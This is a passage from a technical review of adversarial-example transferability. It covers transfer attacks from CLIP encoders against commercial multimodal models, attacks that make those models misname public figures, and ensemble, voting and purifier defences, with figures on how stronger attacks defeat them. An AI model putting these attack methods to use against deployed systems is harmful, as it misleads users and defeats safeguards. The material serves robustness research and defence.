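The similarity peaked at about the same training limits at which attacks aimed at a chosen class transferred best. Springer and colleagues infer that attacks made on standard networks rely on a few very fragile features that the target may not share, while slightly robust networks use more of the features that other networks use. With too much adversarial training, a network ignores many non-robust features that standard networks still depend on, so attacks made on it no longer alter those features. All the source networks were versions of one architecture, and the match between the two peaks is a correlation, but the account explains both the rise in transfer and its later fall.

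*Defense That Attacks*, a more recent comparison that used stronger adversarial training, reports the accuracy of large networks on 2,000 ImageNet pictures after non-targeted attacks at 16/255. Each figure is an average over four sources and eight targets, and lower accuracy means stronger transfer.

| Source | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
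| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The columns are hard to compare with each other because the adversarially trained networks already misclassified about a third of unaltered pictures. Within each column, the adversarially trained sources were stronger, by 35 percentage points against adversarially trained targets but by only 6 against standard ones. The 6-point gain fits the earlier results, because these sources were trained against changes of 2/255 per colour value. Such changes can amount to an ℓ2 distance of about 3, well past the point where Springer and colleagues found that transfer to standard networks peaked.

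*Defense That Attacks* also attributes the effect to shared features. Maps of the pixels that influenced a DenseNet highlighted an ostrich's head, body and legs after adversarial training, but feather texture and background after standard training. Some closely related networks with standard training, such as a small and a large DenseNet, also shared weaknesses. But a few maps cannot establish the cause, and target accuracy does not show whether the networks gave the same wrong class. Gu and colleagues describe two measures that would be more informative: how often an attack transfers, and whether it moves the two models' outputs in the same direction.

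### Commercial models that describe pictures

Researchers have recently used transfer attacks against commercial models that take pictures as input and produce text. They usually make these attacks using the image encoders of publicly available CLIP models. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, rather than a class, and similar pictures get similar embeddings. The attack alters one picture until its embedding resembles that of another picture, which stands in for the chosen class.

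*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested such an attack with three CLIP encoders as sources. The average success rate on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, measured on 100 pairs of pictures, rose steeply with the perturbation size:

| ε | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 4.0% | 28.3% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

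Combining sources again made a large difference. With one encoder instead of three, average success at 16/255 fell to about 14%. Versions of the commercial models that reason at length before answering were about as easy to fool, probably because the attack changes how the model represents the image before the reasoning begins.

In this study, the commercial model described both the altered picture and the picture the attacker was imitating, and another language model, GPT-4o, rated how similar the two descriptions were. A rating above 0.5 counted as a success, which is a different measure from agreement on one of K labels. In a larger test with 1,000 pairs at 16/255, GPT-5.4's descriptions passed that cut-off for 44.5% of pairs, and a cut-off of 0.3 for 75.4%. Two descriptions of a dog on a beach might pass even if they named different breeds, which would be different mistakes under ImageNet's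 labels. Without a fixed list of answers, there is also no simple baseline like 1/(K − 1) for agreement by chance. The rise in success with ε therefore shows that larger perturbations transfer more of the intended content, but not that they stop models from making different mistakes.

An experiment on naming people comes closer to a test with labels. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered photographs of ten public figures, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, to make each person resemble each of the other nine to a group of CLIP encoders. They then asked four commercial models to name the person in each of the 90 altered pictures.

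| Model | Named the chosen person | Did not name the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |

The columns differ by 39 to 62 percentage points, which is the share of pictures for which the model named neither person. In these studies, this is the closest equivalent to a targeted attack failing because the model makes a different mistake, though some of these answers may have named nobody. By this measure, a non-targeted attacker would have succeeded roughly two to four times as often as a targeted one.

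At 4/255, all four models almost never named the chosen person, which matches the 4.0% success rate in the other study. But in one comparison of two smartwatches, Zhang and colleagues used a perturbation of that size to make the picture of the more expensive watch resemble a toy made of candy, and most of the tested models reversed their recommendation. Many misreadings would make the watch look worse, so a model could prefer the other one without recognising the toy. The perturbation size an attacker needs may therefore depend on how many different wrong answers would achieve the attacker's goal.

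Zhang and colleagues suggest that these attacks transfer because the perturbations carry concepts that many models recognise, instead of exploiting one model's boundaries. They illustrated this by adjusting random noise to match a short caption. The result contained a faint figure of the person described and fragments of the words. This supports an explanation based on shared features, at least when the perturbation is partly visible, but it is a single example. The attack was less effective on pictures with prominent text, probably because the models can read the words.

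### Predicting a single case

All the rates above are averages. If 20% of a set of altered images fool a target model, an attacker with 1,000 of them can expect about 200 successes but does not know which ones will work. Katzir and Elovici argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that it is "practically impossible" to predict whether a given example will transfer to a specific model that the attacker cannot inspect. They conclude that researchers have exaggerated the threat to real systems, because an attacker for whom failure has serious consequences cannot rely on an average success rate.

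Later work has looked for what makes transfer more likely, but has not shown that anyone can reliably predict individual cases. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) counts how many attacks on each input produced an example that transferred between small networks, and proposes four factors as guidelines. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) accepts Katzir and Elovici's conclusion and studies how transfer changes with what the attacker knows about the target.

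The results for nearly identical networks suggest that knowing more about the target model would not let an attacker reliably predict its mistakes. In the targeted one-step attack on STL-10, an attacker who had a nearly identical model and assumed that the target would output the same class would have been wrong on at least about a fifth of the examples.

This uncertainty protects a system less if the attacker gets more than one try. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker could test pictures privately on a commercial model before using them in public, and therefore regard their success rates as lower bounds. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance of success, the lowest targeted rate in their test of identities, at least one of five attempts would succeed 71% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because for some pictures, many variants of an attack fail. Each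 test also requires a query to the target model, and transfer was meant to avoid such queries.

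## Whether disagreement between models can protect a system

Disagreement between models makes an attack's result hard to predict, and it might also help a defender. If different models give different answers to an altered image, a system could run several models on every image and compare the results. It could take a vote, which would work if the correct models outnumbered the fooled ones, or it could flag the image for a person to review whenever the models disagree.

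### Votes and alarms

Suppose a system runs three models on an altered picture of a cat. It accepts an answer if at least two models give it, and it raises an alarm unless all three agree.

| Answers | Majority vote | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| cat, cat, dog | cat (correct) | yes |
| cat, dog, frog | none | yes |
| cat, dog, dog | dog (wrong) | yes |
| dog, dog, dog | dog (wrong) | no |

If two of three models make different mistakes and the third is right, the alarm goes off, but there is no majority for the correct answer, "cat". With five models and a rule that the most common answer wins, two correct answers would beat three mistakes that all differ, so a vote can still give the right answer when an attack fools most of the models. If all three models in a three-model system make the same mistake, the vote gives the wrong answer and the alarm doesn't go off.

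An alarm triggered by disagreement between models also goes off on some ordinary images. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained three networks separately on CIFAR-10, and each misclassified 8.3% to 8.7% of unaltered test images. Any error that the other two networks did not repeat would trigger a false alarm.

With two models, an attack that fools one escapes the alarm only if the other makes the same mistake, so the alarm's miss rate equals the same-mistake ratio. In the targeted PGD attack on ResNet-18 described earlier, a comparison with VGG-16 would have caught 91% of the successful examples. Most would have been caught because VGG-16 classified 85% of the successful examples correctly, and different mistakes added only about 5 percentage points. When the attack fooled both networks, they gave the same wrong answer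 63% of the time, and the alarm would have missed those examples.

Larger perturbations make disagreement between models less useful as an alarm, because they fool the second model more often and make it more common for both models to make the same mistake. If 91% of examples fool the second model and the different-mistake ratio is 10%, the alarm catches only 19%. If that ratio held steady as ε grew, the alarm wouldn't fail completely, but most attacks would still go undetected.

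Many systems average the models' probabilities instead of counting votes, so one confident model can outweigh two less confident ones. If one model gives a picture of a cat a 100% probability of being a dog, and two others each give "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the average for "dog" is 60%, although two of the three models are right. Weighting votes by confidence can also help. In an example with a handwritten zero, *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) reports that a majority vote failed under two of six attacks, while a vote weighted by confidence failed under one.

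### Attackers who know every model

None of this protects a system from an attacker with full access to its models. The N-targeted attack and the experiments of Khan and colleagues showed that such an attacker can usually choose each network's answer. The attacker can also aim every network at the same wrong class, which then wins the vote without triggering the alarm.

Waseda and colleagues suggest that the N-targeted attack could also work on a classifier paired with a detector, a separate network that classifies images as adversarial or ordinary. The attacker would aim for a wrong class from the classifier and "ordinary" from the detector. They did not test this, but *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes successful attacks on several combined defences, including a group of detectors. The combinations were not significantly harder to beat than their parts when the attacker took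 the whole system into account.

Waseda and colleagues still see a reason to combine models, because a pattern that only one network relies on has less influence on the ensemble's output. The ensemble should therefore respond mainly to patterns that all its members have learned, but those are also the patterns that help attacks transfer. As a result, combining ordinary networks protects best against perturbations that would have transferred poorly anyway, and a stronger defence has to make the networks less alike.

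### Giving each network its own wrong answers

Pang and colleagues tried to do this with adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), a training method that makes networks agree on the correct class but spread their remaining probability over different wrong classes. For each network, they list the probabilities of the wrong classes and scale the list to length one. With these lists as the columns of a matrix M, they define diversity as

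det(MᵀM)

For two networks, the diversity equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine between their lists of leftover probabilities. If one network gives all its leftover probability to "dog" and the other gives all of it to "frog", c is 0 and the diversity is 1. If both give all of it to "dog", c is 1 and the diversity is 0.

Training rewards the logarithm of this diversity and includes a second term that stops the networks from putting all their probability on the correct class. Pang and colleagues prove that without the second term, the ideal solution leaves no probability for the wrong classes, and the diversity reward has no effect. With three networks and ten classes, the ideal solution gives each network its own three of the nine wrong classes. Since the runner-up class often determines the mistake a network makes near its boundary, ADP is a direct attempt to turn shared mistakes into different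 ones.

The individual networks' error rates on CIFAR-10 rose to between 9.3% and 9.9%, but the error rate of their averaged answer fell slightly, from 6.8% to 6.6%. Pang and colleagues report that targeted and non-targeted attacks transferred less between the networks. They also found that the diversity score could separate adversarial images from ordinary ones, though they tested it with standard attacks that were not designed to keep the score normal.

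ADP raised accuracy from 23.4% to 48.4% against PGD with full access to all three networks at ε = 0.01 (about 2.6/255). *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) attributes much of that gain to an attack that stopped too early. Pang and colleagues had used ten steps of length ε/10, just enough to cover the permitted distance in a straight line. Tripling the step length cut accuracy to 26%, and using 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack several times and adding a second kind, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, cut accuracy to 0%.

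The same paper reports similar failures for two other groups of networks, both at ε = 0.031. In the first group, each network had a different yes-or-no task, and their answers were combined like an error-correcting code. Its accuracy fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. The second group took a majority vote of three networks that stored their numbers with different precision, and its accuracy fell to 1.5%. Running PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities was enough to beat the vote.

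### Giving each network its own weaknesses

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, diversified the non-robust features that networks learn instead of their wrong answers. Suppose the training set contains a picture of a cat, x_cat, and a picture of a dog, x_dog. The method alters the cat picture slightly until one layer h of network A responds to it much as it responds to the dog:

x′ = the image z that minimises ‖h(z) − h(x_dog)‖², subject to ‖z − x_cat‖∞ ≤ ε

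It then trains network B to label x′ "cat". This teaches B to ignore the dog patterns that fool A, but B can still use other non-robust patterns. All the networks take turns in both roles.

In a group of three networks attacked at ε = 0.03 (about 8/255), only 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one DVERGE network also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. These figures count every wrong answer, whether or not the two networks gave the same one. The second DVERGE network therefore usually answers correctly, which helps a vote more than a different wrong answer would.

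The table gives the accuracy of groups of eight networks on CIFAR-10, with all attacks at ε = 0.03. In the transfer tests, Yang and colleagues attacked each image in 30 ways and counted it as correct only if all 30 attacks failed.

| Training | Unaltered images | Transfer from ordinary networks | Transfer from a copy of the defence | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
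| ADP | 93.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 74.9% | not reported | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | not reported | 40.8% |

DVERGE lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by about three points but gave substantial protection against attackers who had only ordinary networks. About half of that protection disappeared when the attacker trained a copy of the defence, and most of it disappeared when the attacker had full access. Training a group of three networks also took longer, at 10.5 hours compared with one hour for ordinary training.

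Making every pair of networks different proved difficult. Yang and colleagues trained one group of five networks with larger perturbations than they recommend for a group of that size, and 79% of the examples made on the second network still fooled the fourth. They did not explain this result.

### Later tests

Standard attacks can overstate how robust such groups are, because the networks' gradients partly cancel when the attacker adds them up. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, designed an attack that gives more weight to the networks whose answers would most change the group's decision and stops pushing on a network once it is fooled. With full access at ε = 0.01, it cut the accuracy of ADP groups under majority voting to between 0.3% and 1.7%. DVERGE did better, and its accuracy depended on how the group combined its answers:

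| DVERGE networks | Majority vote | Averaged probabilities | Summed logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.9% | 25.3% | 36.8% |
| 5 | 34.5% | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| 8 | 46.1% | 55.6% | 60.5% |

Voting was the weakest rule at every size, even though the attacker had to fool at least half of the networks to win a vote. Fooling three of eight networks could be enough when their probabilities were averaged, and fooling two could be enough when their logits were summed. Voting probably did worse because it ignores confidence, so a network that the attack has barely pushed across a boundary counts as much as one that is firmly correct. At ε = 0.02, most of the defences that Yu and colleagues tested had accuracy at or near zero, whichever rule they used.

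More recent methods usually add adversarial training. *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement to find where a group of three networks needs more training, rather than training the networks to differ. When training one network, the method gives extra weight to images on which the other two differ in how much probability they assign to the correct class. The group's answer is least secure on those images, and the third network can make it correct.

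Li, Guo and colleagues compared their method with adversarially trained versions of the earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack at ε = 0.031. Accuracy under attack was 36.1% for ADP, 44.3% for DVERGE and 51.8% for their own method, and all three scored 84% to 86% on unaltered images. They had an interest in the outcome, but AutoAttack is probably a fair test here. Although it had missed weaknesses in groups without adversarial training, Yu and colleagues' stronger attack lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained DVERGE groups with averaged probabilities by less than 0.2 points more than AutoAttack did.

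It is less clear how much of this robustness comes from diversity. When Yang and colleagues added DVERGE to adversarial training, accuracy rose on unaltered images and against transferred attacks, but fell from 48.9% to 40.8% against attackers with full access. They suggest that a network has limited capacity, so learning varied non-robust features leaves less room for robust ones.

*Two is Better than One* (2025) prunes one network in different ways to make several smaller ones, then picks the groups whose members are least likely to fail together. Its score counts failures without regard to which wrong class each network predicts, so it would rate two networks that always make the same mistake no worse than two that fail equally often but always make different mistakes. An alarm triggered by disagreement would catch only the second pair's mistakes.

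### When defences grow alike

Defences that developers build separately may also have the same weaknesses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang and colleagues tested this on eight purifiers, which clean an image before passing it to a classifier. Two were blurring filters, one was JPEG compression and five were based on diffusion models.

Each purifier worked well against an attack computed on the classifier alone. Ordinary PGD of this kind, at 4/255, succeeded against the eight purifiers only 16% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues then ran PGD through a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion method called DDIM, and averaged the gradient over five random runs at each step. This attack had no access to the other purifiers but succeeded 58.0% to 96.2% of the time. Its average success rate was 79.5% against the eight purifiers, or 80.4% with the unpurified classifier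 included.

The experiment held almost everything fixed except the purifier. All the attacks used the same source purifier and the same 500 images, which every system had classified correctly before the attack. The same standard ResNet-50 followed every purifier, so the attacker had an exact copy of the classifier, which many real attackers would not have.

Wang and colleagues argue that the shared classifier alone does not explain the result. Attacks they computed through DDIM succeeded against DiffPure, one of the diffusion methods, 63.6% of the time, but those computed through a simple blurring filter succeeded only 7.4% of the time. The purifier matters, but a different classifier might still have blocked many of the attacks, since plain PGD at 4/255 had barely transferred between standard classifiers of different designs.

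To look for a cause, they added random noise to images and mapped which pixels still changed unpredictably after cleaning. The maps were similar for every pair of purifiers. Stronger purifiers left fewer sensitive pixels, which may explain why DDIM was the better source. A perturbation that survives strong cleaning is likely to survive weak cleaning too, but the reverse is not true.

They found a similar pattern in systems that answer questions about pictures, where the robust systems were each hard to fool but shared most of their weaknesses. With the language model held fixed, a direct attack on a system with a robust image encoder called SimCLIP changed 12.8% of its correct answers to wrong ones. An attack computed on another robust encoder, FARE, changed 11.6%. Attacks computed on a standard CLIP encoder never succeeded against SimCLIP.

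Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should make it a security goal for defences to have different weaknesses, as well as for each one to be robust. An attacker can develop adversarial images against a public defence and then use them against a private one of the same kind. Some systems switch at random between defences to hide which one is active, but this helps little if one image defeats them all. A stronger future attack could also break a whole family of defences at once. Wang and colleagues recommend training defences to rely on different robust features or to have less similar gradients, and testing whether attacks on one defence also work on others.

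They did not build such a defence, and earlier attempts suggest that it could look more robust than it is, because the models' different gradients can confuse the attack. A vote of eight networks trained with GAL, a method that makes their gradients dissimilar, kept 55.4% accuracy under ordinary attacks at ε = 0.01, but only 20.2% under Yu and colleagues' attack. Robust models may also be limited in how much they can differ, because restricting them to the features people use leaves fewer patterns to divide among them.

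The 80.4% figure counts any wrong answer, so it does not measure how often an alarm comparing several purifiers would have gone off. The purifiers all fed the same classifier, which makes identical mistakes more likely. Wang and colleagues did not test transfer between families of defence, such as from an adversarially trained classifier to a purifier. A system that combined the two might keep more of the disagreement that an alarm needs.
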